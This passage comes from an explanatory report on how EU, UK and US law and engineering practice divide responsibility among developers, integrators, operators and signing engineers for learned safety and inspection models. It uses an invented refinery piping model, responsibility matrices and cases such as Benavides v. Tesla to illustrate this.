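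At present, the manufacturer of a frozen press detector will probably need a notified body whichever reading is correct. Devices that detect people also appear in Part B of the same annex, which lets the manufacturer declare conformity without a notified body only if it fully applies harmonised standards (European standards with official legal recognition) and these cover all the relevant requirements. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), published by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, notes that no harmonised standards for AI are yet available under the regulation.

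### Who counts as the manufacturer or provider?

Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer is whoever makes a machine, or has it made, and markets it under its own name. A company that builds a machine for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. The AI Act's corresponding term is "provider", and its "deployer" is roughly what engineers call the operator. Neither law has a separate category for integrators, so an integrator's duties depend on what it does.

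*Article 25*, as amended and published online by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lists three ways another company can become the provider of a high-risk system. It can put its own name on the system, modify it substantially, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an integrator might buy the piping model, which the developer sells as a planning aid, and connect it to a gas network's valves so that it isolates thin pipes automatically. The integrator would then become the provider because it has given the model a safety purpose.

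The original developer then stops being the provider of that system but has to help the new provider. The Omnibus specifies that this help can include technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The developer does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Such a statement in the product terms could therefore leave the integrator with all the provider's duties but little of the information it needs to fulfil them.

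Article 25(4) may still help the integrator, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools or components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The developer's exemption covers only Article 25(2). Article 25(4) has its own exemption for suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. The text does not make clear what happens if a developer has forbidden the use and refuses to sign, so an integrator would be wise to settle this before buying.

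Breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) can now lead to fines, because the Omnibus adds them to the list in Article 99(4). The maximum fine is EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and now also for slightly larger "small mid-caps", the maximum is the lower of the two. A small mid-cap developer with a turnover of EUR 100 million would therefore risk at most EUR 3 million, while a large supplier with a turnover of EUR 2 billion would risk up to EUR 60 million.

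*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that the AI Act does not address who is responsible when a company fine-tunes a general-purpose AI model. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold for becoming the provider of the modified model at one third of the computing power used to train the original. An integrator that fine-tunes a large language model to draft pipe-stress calculations will seldom come near that threshold, so it will not usually become the model's provider, but it can still become the provider of the system it builds.

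### When a modification creates a new manufacturer

A company that substantially modifies a machine becomes its manufacturer. According to Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the company must then repeat the conformity assessment and issue a new CE marking, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. Private individuals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt.

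Under the definition, the change can be physical or digital, but it must come after the machine has been sold or put into service, and the manufacturer must not have planned it. It must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either guards or protective devices that cannot be added without changing the existing safety control system, or further measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

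Suppose a factory retrains the press detector on its own images, and the detector then misses more gloved hands. This is a digital change that the manufacturer did not plan, and it increases an existing risk. If the factory now needs a light curtain and has to alter the safety control system to add it, the modification is substantial. If reinstalling the old model would solve the problem, the modification is arguably not substantial, even though the press was just as dangerous in the meantime. The factory might then not count as a manufacturer, but it would still have its duties as an employer.

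The AI Act defines substantial modification more broadly. A change to a high-risk system is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose. A drop in accuracy could be enough, even if no new guard is needed. Neither definition covers how engineers should retest a changed model.

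### What each party has to do

A manufacturer must ensure that its machine meets the essential health and safety requirements, complete the conformity assessment and affix the CE marking. It must keep the technical documentation for at least ten years and, if authorities make a reasoned request, give them any source code in the documentation that they need to check compliance. If the manufacturer has reason to believe that a machine does not comply, it must correct, withdraw or recall the machine.

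For high-risk AI, the AI Act adds requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider must also have a quality management system, monitor the AI after sale, and report serious incidents. The delegated acts for machinery have to reflect all these requirements.

Article 25 and Article 26, which contains the duties of deployers, no longer apply directly to machinery, and the legislators' instructions to the Commission mention neither. A press manufacturer that buys a detection model therefore cannot rely on the AI Act to obtain the developer's failure data and has to secure it by contract. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. For machinery, a comparable duty would have to come from other law, such as national rules on consulting employees.

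Companies can still have strict duties when they use a system that is not high-risk. If the invented refinery stores enough hazardous material, it comes under the EU's Seveso III Directive on major accidents. Its safety management system must then control the risks of ageing equipment and corrosion, whatever method its engineers use to estimate wall thickness. The AI Act adds a mild duty to support the AI literacy of staff who use the model. Since the Omnibus, companies do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

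### The dispute over machinery

Legislators moved machinery to Section B to prevent overlap between two laws. According to EUROGIP, the expected benefit is that a manufacturer should not have to assess its AI safety component under the AI Act and then assess the whole machine again under the Machinery Regulation. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), both lawyers, similarly describe the change as a simplification meant to maintain an equivalent level of protection.

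Two representatives of the European Trade Union Confederation object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026). They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake. The driver stops just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They argue that the AI Act would have imposed binding requirements on such a system, whereas the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent ones until the Commission writes them. They add that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot replace it.

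This objection is partly overstated. The Machinery Regulation already requires a notified body to assess self-evolving safety systems, and it sets requirements for self-evolving control systems. Even without the move, the AI Act's rules would not have applied before August 2028, because the Omnibus postponed them to that date for all regulated products. The forklift's emergency braking would also remain a safety component under the new definition, because its purpose is to prevent injury.

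Their stronger concern is that the Commission's delegated acts could arrive late or reflect the AI Act's requirements in a weaker form. Ståhl and Romani also point out that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication. The legislators kept those for lifts and pressure equipment, which stayed in Section A. Recital 42 justifies the different treatment of machines by "the specific nature of machinery and the machinery sector", but does not explain what that nature is. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

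Industry has a better case on timing. In 2025, the machinery associations asked for at least 24 more months before the Machinery Regulation's AI provisions applied, because the provisions' meaning was still unsettled. IBF Solutions reports that a second paper, in March 2026, dropped the request without giving reasons. The second paper put compliance costs at more than EUR 1 million per machine platform, but that figure was for cybersecurity, not the AI rules.

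According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines for AI Act standards in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared, on quality management. Manufacturers of AI-equipped machines may rely on AI Act standards until the Machinery Regulation has its own, but these do not yet cover much. Ahmadi and Haas advise manufacturers to assess risks against current technical standards in the meantime, and to also consider the state of science and technology if they want to avoid liability.

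### Who pays for harm?

Compliance with safety law does not decide who compensates an injured worker. The main EU-wide law on compensation is the Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

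Software now expressly counts as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or on its own. The developer of the piping model could therefore be liable to a worker burned in a leak, even though it did no physical work on the pipes. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

Liability can also continue after the sale. A product remains under its manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, itself or through someone else. If retraining makes some of the piping model's estimates worse, the developer cannot escape liability by showing that the original version was sound. The developer can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety. If the refinery makes a substantial modification outside the developer's control, the refinery takes on the manufacturer's liability for it.

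The burned worker would find it difficult to prove a defect in a neural network. Once the worker has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results for elbows. The court must limit the disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

The court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, when the worker shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer can rebut each presumption, and good records make that much easier.

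These rules protect people, and they exclude property used only for professional purposes. If the directive had applied to the Philadelphia refinery fire, the five injured workers could have claimed compensation under it, but the company could not have claimed for the damage to its plant. To recover such losses, an operator has to rely on its contracts, its insurance or national law.

National law also still governs claims that an operator used AI carelessly. In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have given claimants in such cases access to evidence and a presumption that the careless act caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025, it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A worker who blames the refinery for relying on the model may therefore face different rules of proof in France than in Poland.

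### The United Kingdom and the United States

British law regulates the piping model mainly through the duties of the company that uses the pipes. Under the Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000, the user of a pressure system within their scope needs a written scheme of examination that a competent person has drawn up or certified as suitable. A model can inform the intervals in that scheme but cannot certify them. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 puts duties on employers and on those who design, manufacture or supply articles for use at work. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the older European approach to product liability and does not expressly name software as a product.

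Some EU product rules still apply in Northern Ireland. Its Department for the Economy (2026) explains that these include the machinery amendments in the Omnibus but not its other provisions.

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, applies to refineries that hold listed chemicals above set quantities. It requires the employer to inspect piping at intervals consistent with manufacturers' recommendations and good engineering practice, and more often if operating experience shows the need. The employer must also record the date, the inspector's name and the results. An operator that used a model to lengthen the intervals would have to defend the longer intervals as good engineering practice. Compensation for defective products is mostly a matter of state law.

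### How one jury divided the fault

The best-known court decision to split fault between the supplier of a learned driving system and its user is *Benavides v. Tesla*, in which a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in Florida. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system was reaching for a dropped phone when the car ran through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked vehicle.

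In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about USD 129 million, of which Tesla's share was about USD 43 million, and added USD 200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla asked the trial court to overturn the verdict and said it would appeal. Even if the verdict stands, the jury's division of fault would not bind other courts.

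In an industrial case, the signing engineer is a professional who may have weeks to question an estimate, whereas the Tesla driver was a private customer who had to react within seconds. The engineer's employer also chose the model and set the procedure for using it. These differences could shift more of the fault to the engineer and the employer, although the engineer may have had no way to see that the estimate was wrong. American workers' compensation laws also generally prevent employees from suing their own employer for negligence, so an injured worker has a strong reason to sue the developer instead.

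The Florida jury's division of fault limited Tesla's compensatory payment to its own third. Under the EU Product Liability Directive, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. If a defect in the piping model and a mistake by the signing engineer together led to a leak, the burned worker could claim full compensation from the developer. The developer would then have to recover the engineer's or the refinery's share under national law or any contract the companies had signed.

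## Dividing responsibility between developer, integrator, operator and signing engineer

The law mostly decides who pays after someone gets hurt, not who should check whether the hypothetical refinery's piping model works on pipe elbows. Unless the companies agree in advance who will check, the developer can assume that the refinery will do it, while the refinery assumes that the developer already has.

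### Four meanings of "responsible"

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four things people can mean when they say that the developer or the engineer was responsible for a leak. The distinctions follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

| Sense | What has to be true | In the piping example |
|---|---|---|
| Role | The party has a task or duty | The integrator has to attach each estimate to the right pipe |
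| Causal | Something the party did or failed to do was one of the causes | The signing engineer approved a date that was too late |
| Moral | The party was a cause, could have acted otherwise, could have foreseen the harm and fell short of a duty or standard of care | The developer knew that the model failed on elbows and kept quiet |
| Legal liability | The law makes the party pay or punishes it | The refinery pays compensation for its employee's negligence |

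Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory for causal responsibility. Something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together enough to produce the outcome. An overestimate, a skipped measurement and a signature can therefore all be causes of the same leak. An investigator who finds that the engineer's signature was a cause has established only one of the conditions for blame, usually the easiest.

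A learned model can have a task and cause harm. According to this account, it cannot deserve blame because it cannot choose to act otherwise, and it cannot be liable because no legal system treats it as a person.

Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) note in *What's my role?* that the law can hold a party vicariously responsible for harm it did nothing to cause. A contract that makes the refinery "responsible for all outputs" may therefore settle only who pays, without assigning anyone to check the pipe elbows.

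### Matthias's responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that any allocation of duties can fully work for machines that learn. The best-known argument is in Matthias, *The responsibility gap* (2004), and it runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and having a choice.
2. The operating manual of an ordinary machine transfers control from manufacturer to user. If the machine behaves as specified, the user answers for the consequences. If it does not, the manufacturer does.
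3. When a machine keeps learning in use, neither of them can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. Often nobody can supervise it either, because it is too fast, has better information than its supervisor, or would cost too much to watch.
5. For some of the harm such machines do, it is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible.

In an example from Matthias, an adaptive lift strands an executive for half an hour and makes him miss a meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Matthias does not expect society to give up such machines, so he concludes that moral practice and the law have to change.

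The argument applies better to the lift than to the refinery, where the piping model changes only when the developer releases a new version and a signing engineer can spend days considering a date. Matthias rejects expert checking as a solution because he is thinking of machines built for places without experts, such as a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, but the refinery employs corrosion engineers.

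Part of the argument still applies, because nobody at the refinery can predict the model's error on a particular elbow. Staff may know that 98% of its estimates are good enough, but Matthias says in a footnote that such a statistic does not help to assign responsibility because it is no guarantee. That seems wrong for engineering. Nobody can predict when a particular relief valve will stick, but someone who knows its failure rate decides that the rate is low enough for the job, and could have refused the valve. Someone can likewise answer for the decision to rely on the piping model, even if nobody could have foreseen the individual error.

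### Replies to the argument

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses a reply by the philosophers Simpson and Müller. They argue that society accepts some bridge collapses for which nobody is to blame, if engineers took reasonable precautions and made the risk as low as technology allows, and that it could accept the same for AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this comes close to assuming the answer, because the dispute is about whether anyone can set such standards of care for AI. For now they have a point, because the ISO/IEC standard for AI in safety functions is still unfinished.

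Their own view is that Matthias describes only one of at least four gaps:

- A culpability gap, in which harm results from wrong behaviour but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse.
- A moral accountability gap, in which people cannot explain their own decisions to one another. The signing engineer may be unable to tell a colleague why a pipe can wait three years.
- A public accountability gap, in which a public body cannot explain its decisions to citizens. This could arise if a safety regulator used a model to choose which refineries to inspect.
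- An active responsibility gap, in which the people who build or use a system do not see preventing harm as their job, or lack the ability or motivation to do it.

A remedy for one gap can leave the others open. Strict liability would compensate a burned worker, but the engineer still could not explain an estimate of 8.0 mm. The active gap deserves the most attention before an accident. If the developer's data scientists think their job is to reduce average error, they may never ask how thin the elbows get.

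Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that companies and bureaucracies produced culpability gaps long before machine learning, because many people each contributed a little to the result. At the Philadelphia refinery, successive owners left the elbow that ruptured without a measuring point, and no learned model was involved. Some gaps that seem to be created by AI come from poorly allocated responsibility, which companies can fix.

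For opaque AI in healthcare, Nyholm and Lang propose that the parties voluntarily take on some responsibility for harm even where they are not strictly to blame. For example, the piping developer could agree to investigate every serious overestimate, whether or not it was at fault. A supplier with enough bargaining power can decline to do this. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

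For decision support like the refinery's, allocating responsibility well should close most of the gap. A leak could still happen even if everyone worked carefully with the information they had. There might then be nobody to blame, but someone would still have to compensate the injured and change the procedure.

### The moral crumple zone

When companies allocate duties badly, blame tends to fall on the nearest person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. According to a summary by the ethnography organisation EPIC, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the person's expense, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Porter and colleagues call the legal version a "liability sink".

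Elish's two main historical cases are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, but the control-room indicator light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The control-room operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The presidential commission found that their actions had turned an incident into a serious accident, but it also criticised their training, their procedures, the design of the control room and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents. The control-room operators lacked knowledge they needed, which fits the idea of a crumple zone, but the commission did not put all the blame on them.

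On Flight 447, ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. All 228 people on board died. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became too low to be valid and came back when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to set off the alarm. The crew's actions were certainly a cause, but blame depends on whether the pilots could have understood what was happening, which is much less clear.

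Porter and colleagues add the example of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and Ryan and colleagues trace the responsibilities in detail. The car's software kept reclassifying Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle, and lost the record of her path each time, so it could not predict the collision in time. Uber had deactivated an automatic braking system and did little to check that its safety drivers were paying attention. The driver was distracted and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family.

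This is the clearest of the three cases of legal blame falling on one person, but the driver did bear some responsibility, because the job was to watch the road. Ryan and colleagues hesitate to call Uber's poor risk analysis voluntary, since staff were under heavy pressure to deliver. That pressure might excuse an individual engineer, but it is a weak excuse for the company, whose managers decided how to respond to it.

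Organisations do not always escape blame. In September 2026, a Paris court convicted the airline Swiftair of manslaughter over a 2014 crash and imposed the maximum fine of EUR 225,000, according to allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026). Elish chose high-profile accidents, which can show that moral crumple zones exist but not how common they are. The refinery's signing engineer is still clearly at risk, because the engineer's name is on the document that people will look at after a leak.

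### Assigning the decisions

Ryan and colleagues offer a method for finding such problems in advance. A team lists the people, organisations and AI systems involved in operation, and what each does and uses. It then traces these back to the development tasks behind them and draws the connections. For each task, the team asks whether it could be missing, insufficient, duplicated, late, wrong, or given to someone unsuitable or overloaded. Ryan and colleagues tried the method on the Tempe crash, whose outcome they already knew, and on a diabetes prediction tool they are developing. Neither trial shows that the method prevents accidents, but it requires few resources and covers the right kinds of problem.

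For the refinery, the procedure comes down to four steps.

Working backwards from the leak produces a better list of decisions and hazards than starting from the software, because it also brings up tasks such as keeping the record of each pipe's steel up to date.

**Each decision should have one accountable owner.** The owner should be a named person or post, rather than "the refinery", so that people know whom to contact. Several people can do the work, but if two people each have the final say, each can wait for the other to decide.

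The owner of a duty needs the relevant information, skill and time, and the authority to change the decision. Porter and colleagues add that the duty must not conflict with the owner's other duties. For example, an inspection manager whose bonus depends on postponing inspections should not decide alone which ones to postpone. The owner's authority must also have an effect in practice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, where work can continue after a rejection is recorded, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what can happen next. If the maintenance system books the model's date while the signing engineer is still considering it, the refinery has only an advisory review.

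The signing engineer needs enough time to check the model's estimates. Suppose the model produces 3,000 estimates a year and a proper check takes 15 minutes, so the checks need 750 hours. If the engineer has only 200 hours, that leaves four minutes for each estimate. The refinery can pay for more engineers, or it can have the engineer check 800 estimates properly and use the stored fallback dates for the other 2,200 pipes. If it does neither, the engineer will be held responsible for estimates they had no time to check properly.

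**Each party should write down its assumptions.** The developer may assume that pipes are straight, the integrator that pipe numbers in two databases match, and the signing engineer that the refinery has not switched to a more corrosive crude oil. For each assumption, the parties should record who relies on it, who would notice if it failed and who must then act. The purchasing department would be the first to notice a change of crude oil, but it probably doesn't know about the piping model, so someone has to tell it whom to contact.

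### Counting the assignments

Companies often record the result in a RACI matrix. R marks whoever does the work, A the accountable owner, C those whose advice the owner seeks, and I those whom the owner informs. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, propose a simple measure of whether such a matrix is complete:

completeness = (critical decisions with at least one R and exactly one A) ÷ (all critical decisions)

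They want the score to be 1 before a safety-relevant stage goes ahead, and they count incident types as well as decisions.

Yang and colleagues' measure can find real ambiguities. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) contains a matrix for governing software agents, with seven activities, six of which have exactly one accountable owner. The other, putting a new policy into production, has two, so the matrix scores 6/7, or about 0.86. The second owner looks deliberate, because this activity requires two signatures, but the measure cannot distinguish a deliberate double check from confusion. A company could keep both signatures and still score 1 by making one person accountable and giving the other a veto.

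Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not measure whether the assigned party will decide correctly. A refinery could make a trainee accountable for every decision and still score 1. *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (2023) is stricter and requires responsible people to also have the necessary technical knowledge and expertise. A less obvious weakness is that the score covers only the decisions on the list, so a matrix that omits elbows because nobody thought of them can still get a perfect score.

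### How the mobile-robot standards divide the work

The American R15.08 standards for industrial mobile robots divide safety duties by party. The Association for Advancing Automation, an industry body, addressed Part 1 (2020) to the robot's manufacturer and Part 2 (2023) to the integrator who builds robots into an application at a particular site. Part 3 is for the user, the company that runs the robots. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) announced Part 3 on 30 September and describes it as covering the user's responsibilities for safe daily operation.

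An invented case shows why the user needed a part. A manufacturer measures a robot's stopping distance as 1.2 m with a full load on dry concrete. The integrator relies on this figure and puts a pedestrian crossing 2 m beyond a blind corner. Another machine then leaks coolant onto the floor, and the robot needs 2.4 m to stop. The manufacturer's measurement was correct and the integrator's layout followed from it, but the crossing is now dangerous, and only the user is there every day to notice the coolant.

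The manufacturer's part of R15.08 came out almost six years before the user's part. Companies that buy learned models similarly get plenty of documentation about the product but much less about the conditions they must maintain for it to work. R15.08 does not cover inspection software, but the refinery can copy its structure by giving each party a separate list of duties and writing down the assumptions on both sides.

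### What professional bodies expect of the signing engineer

In the United States, a licensed engineer who seals a document must have been in responsible charge of the work. The model law of NCEES, the council of state licensing boards, defines responsible charge as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) adds that reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them is not enough if the engineer was not involved in their development.

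NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied these ideas to AI in Case 24-02. An engineer used AI to draft a report on groundwater contamination, and AI-assisted software to draw plans for groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but only skimmed the plans, in which the client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The Board found that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge of the plans, though it did not object to the use of AI as such. It also criticised the engineer for putting the client's private information into an open AI tool without permission.

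The Board treated AI like other design software and found no duty to disclose its use to the client unless the contract required it. The comparison is debatable because a client has some idea of what can go wrong in a conventional pipe-stress program but may not expect AI to invent text or omit a safety feature. The refinery can avoid the dispute by requiring its engineers and contractors to disclose any use of AI that affects an inspection date.

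NSPE's code also forbids engineers to sign documents on subjects in which they lack competence, and the UK's Engineering Council expects engineers to work only where they are competent or under competent supervision. For the piping model, the engineer has to know which pipes the developer tested, how large the errors usually are and what physical evidence would contradict an estimate, but need not know how to train a neural network. The American Society of Civil Engineers states in Policy Statement 573 that AI cannot be accountable and cannot replace an engineer's professional judgement.

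Responsible charge is a problem for the refinery because the signing engineer did not help develop the model. Engineers already sign work based on finite-element programs they did not write, and nobody objects, because they choose the method, supply the inputs and judge the result. The signing engineer should have the same control here, deciding which pipes the model may cover and not just approving the dates it displays.

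Many US states exempt engineers who work in-house for industrial companies from licensing, so the refinery's signing engineer may be unlicensed and therefore not bound by these rules. In that case, the refinery's own procedure has to impose equivalent duties.

### When the supplier disclaims engineering use

Suppose the integrator adds a general-purpose language model to read decades of scanned inspection reports and extract thickness readings for the piping model. The supplier provides the language model "as is", under terms that exclude engineering use and cap damages at the fees paid. The supplier will not say what data it trained the language model on.

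The developer's disclaimer affects who can recover money from whom, but it does not reduce the risk that the model reads 6.1 mm as 8.1 mm. It also does not bind a burned worker, who never signed the contract, and EU law does not let a manufacturer contract out of its product liability to injured people. The disclaimer may still hold between the companies. The integrator chose the language model and built it into the product, so the integrator has to be accountable for the readings. If the integrator's contract also disclaims the readings, the duty passes to the refinery, which should know this before it signs.

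The integrator can check the model's readings without access to the training data. It can have inspectors transcribe a few hundred of the refinery's scans and compare their transcriptions with the model's readings. The scans should come from unpublished reports, because published ones could have been in the language model's training data. The integrator can also reject any reading that shows a pipe getting thicker, unless the refinery has replaced the pipe. The comparison gives an error rate for the refinery's own documents, though neither check explains why the model makes mistakes.

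A test result is worth little if the supplier can change the model at any time, so the most useful contract term is probably a fixed version, with notice before the supplier withdraws it. The integrator should also ask for a list of known failures, permission to test, and help after an incident. If a large supplier refuses to negotiate, the integrator can run an open-weight model on its own computers, where nobody else can change it. Otherwise, the integrator should have a person check every extracted reading against the scan. If that costs more than typing in the readings by hand, there is no reason to use the language model.

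Contracts with the piping model's developer deserve the same care. They should specify who must report a newly discovered fault, to whom and how quickly, which matters more than the price. "The developer will notify the refinery's inspection manager within two working days of finding an error above 1 mm" is better than "The developer will inform the customer of material issues", which gives no named contact, deadline or error threshold.

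### A responsibility matrix for the piping model

The invented refinery's first draft covers eleven decisions. Nobody is accountable for stating which pipes the developer tested, and both the developer and the integrator have the final say over new versions. The draft therefore scores 9/11, or about 0.82. After a meeting, the parties agree on this version, which scores 1:

| Decision | Developer's product lead | Integrator's project lead | Inspection manager | Signing engineer | Shift supervisor |
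|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State which pipes the developer tested and where the model fails | R, A | I | I | C | |
| Approve the pipes on which the refinery may use the model | C | C | R | A | |
| Check readings that the language model extracts from scans | I | R, A | C | I | |
| Attach each estimate and its known limits to the right pipe | C | R, A | C | I | |
| Keep thickness readings and steel records correct | | I | R, A | C | |
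| Measure pipes at points the model did not choose | | | R, A | C | |
| Set the next inspection date | | | I | R, A | |
| Set a fallback date for each pipe | | | R | A | |
| Accept a new model version | C | R | A | C | |
| Isolate a leaking pipe | | | I | I | R, A |
| Suspend the model after a serious error | I | R | A | C | I |

The language model's supplier has no column because it has accepted no duties. The developer knows most about the piping model but is accountable for only one decision. That is reasonable as long as it makes that decision well, since it cannot see the refinery's pipes.

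### Tracing one leak through the matrix

Suppose the model estimates that an elbow's wall is 8.0 mm thick. As before, the refinery's fixed limit puts the next inspection three years away, and the signing engineer approves the date. But the thinnest part of the wall is 4.0 mm thick and is losing 1.5 mm a year because the fast-flowing liquid wears away the bend. After two and a half years only 0.25 mm is left, and the elbow bursts. The shift supervisor isolates the pipe within minutes, but the leak burns a worker.

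The investigators work backwards and find that the developer had told the integrator that only 12 of the 4,000 training readings came from elbows. The integrator's screen had no space for the warning, so the project lead put it on page 60 of a manual. The inspection manager had postponed the independent measurements for two years to save money. The signing engineer had approved the model for every pipe in the unit, including elbows, and saw only "8.0 mm" when setting the date.

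All four were causes of the leak, but they do not deserve equal blame. The integrator knew about the warning and was responsible for passing it on, but withheld it. The inspection manager cancelled the check most likely to have caught the error. If a senior manager had cut the budget and left the inspection manager no choice, much of the blame for cancelling the check would move to the senior manager, who is not in the matrix.

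The signing engineer deserves little blame for the date, because nothing on the screen gave a reason to doubt it, but deserves more for approving the list of pipes. Corrosion engineers know that elbows can wear faster than straight pipe, and the matrix entitled the signing engineer to be consulted about the developer's tests. A competent engineer should have asked how many elbows those tests included. If the warning had been on the screen and the engineer had missed it in a four-minute check, whoever set that workload would share the blame.

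The developer did what the matrix required, but the requirement was too weak. With 12 elbow readings, the model should have given no estimate for elbows. The refinery would then have inspected the pipe immediately, which was its fallback for unmeasured pipes.

On the day of the leak, the matrix still scored 1. The refinery now adds to the list the decision to confirm, before each release, that every known limit appears on the engineer's screen. The integrator does this check, and the signing engineer is accountable for it and can block the release. The inspection manager can no longer postpone independent measurements without the engineer's written agreement. Both changes add to the engineer's work, so the refinery also gives the engineer more hours.

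## Setting operating limits and measuring predictability

Under the refinery's responsibility matrix, the developer must state which pipes it tested the model on and where the model fails, and the inspection manager must approve the pipes on which the refinery may use it. To do this well, both need measurements of how predictable the model is. People use "predictable" to mean three different things.

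One kind of predictability is repeatability, which means that the same input always gives the same output. It is the easiest kind to test and the least informative, since a model that returned 8.0 mm for every pipe would be repeatable. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, a framework for deciding how AI may take part in each step of an engineering workflow, warns that even for conventional tools "repeatability is not validation". Repeatability still helps, because testers cannot study a failure they cannot reproduce. The piping network gives the same estimate every time once the developer has frozen it, but the language model that reads scanned inspection reports may not, because such models often pick among likely words at random. The integrator can run 50 scans 20 times each and count the readings that change.

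Engineers can use a bound on a model's error to plan inspections. If the model's estimates of wall thickness are within 0.5 mm of the true value, an estimate of 8.0 mm means the wall is at least 7.5 mm thick, and the signing engineer can calculate an inspection date from that figure.

The bound will not hold for every pipe, so the refinery also needs a warning when it fails. A model can have small errors on familiar pipes and still give no warning when a pipe is unfamiliar.

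### Writing the operating domain

The operating domain is the stated range of conditions for which the developer built and tested the model. For the invented piping model it might look like this:

| Condition | Inside the domain | How the refinery checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Straight pipe | Piping drawings |
| Steel | Carbon steel with its composition on record | Material certificates |
| Temperature | 40 to 250 °C | Thermocouples |
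| Flow speed | Up to 3 m/s | Flow meters |
| Crude oil | Grades in the training data | Notice from the purchasing department |
| Last ultrasonic reading | Less than ten years old | Inspection database |

The last column matters as much as the middle one. If the refinery has no certificate for a pipe's steel, it cannot tell whether the pipe is inside the domain, so it should treat the pipe as outside it and use the fallback date.

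Setting a separate range for each variable can hide gaps in the data. The developer may have plenty of readings from hot pipes and from fast-flowing ones, but none from a pipe that is both. Dividing temperature, flow, crude oil and pipe age into three bands each gives 81 combinations, and the developer should count the readings in each. An empty combination belongs outside the domain unless corrosion engineers can justify including it.

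How often each condition occurs also matters. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes the domain with probabilities, so that testers can draw random cases from it and calculate how many they need. It notes that existing test cases often do not follow that distribution. The refinery's old readings probably do not either, since inspectors measure most where they expect corrosion and least where they would need scaffolding. An average error over those readings applies to the places inspectors measured, which may differ a lot from the places where the refinery wants to use the model. Choosing some test locations at random would fix this, but the refinery would need scaffolding to reach some of them.

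The test measurements also have errors. Suppose the ultrasonic gauge is accurate to 0.2 mm. If the model and the gauge differ by 0.4 mm, the model could be wrong by 0.6 mm. To show that the model is within 0.5 mm, the developer can count only differences of up to 0.3 mm as passes. The gauge also measures the thickness at one spot, while the leak will start at the thinnest spot, so the developer has to say whether the model estimates the thickness at the measured spot or the minimum thickness.

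### When the test data are not new

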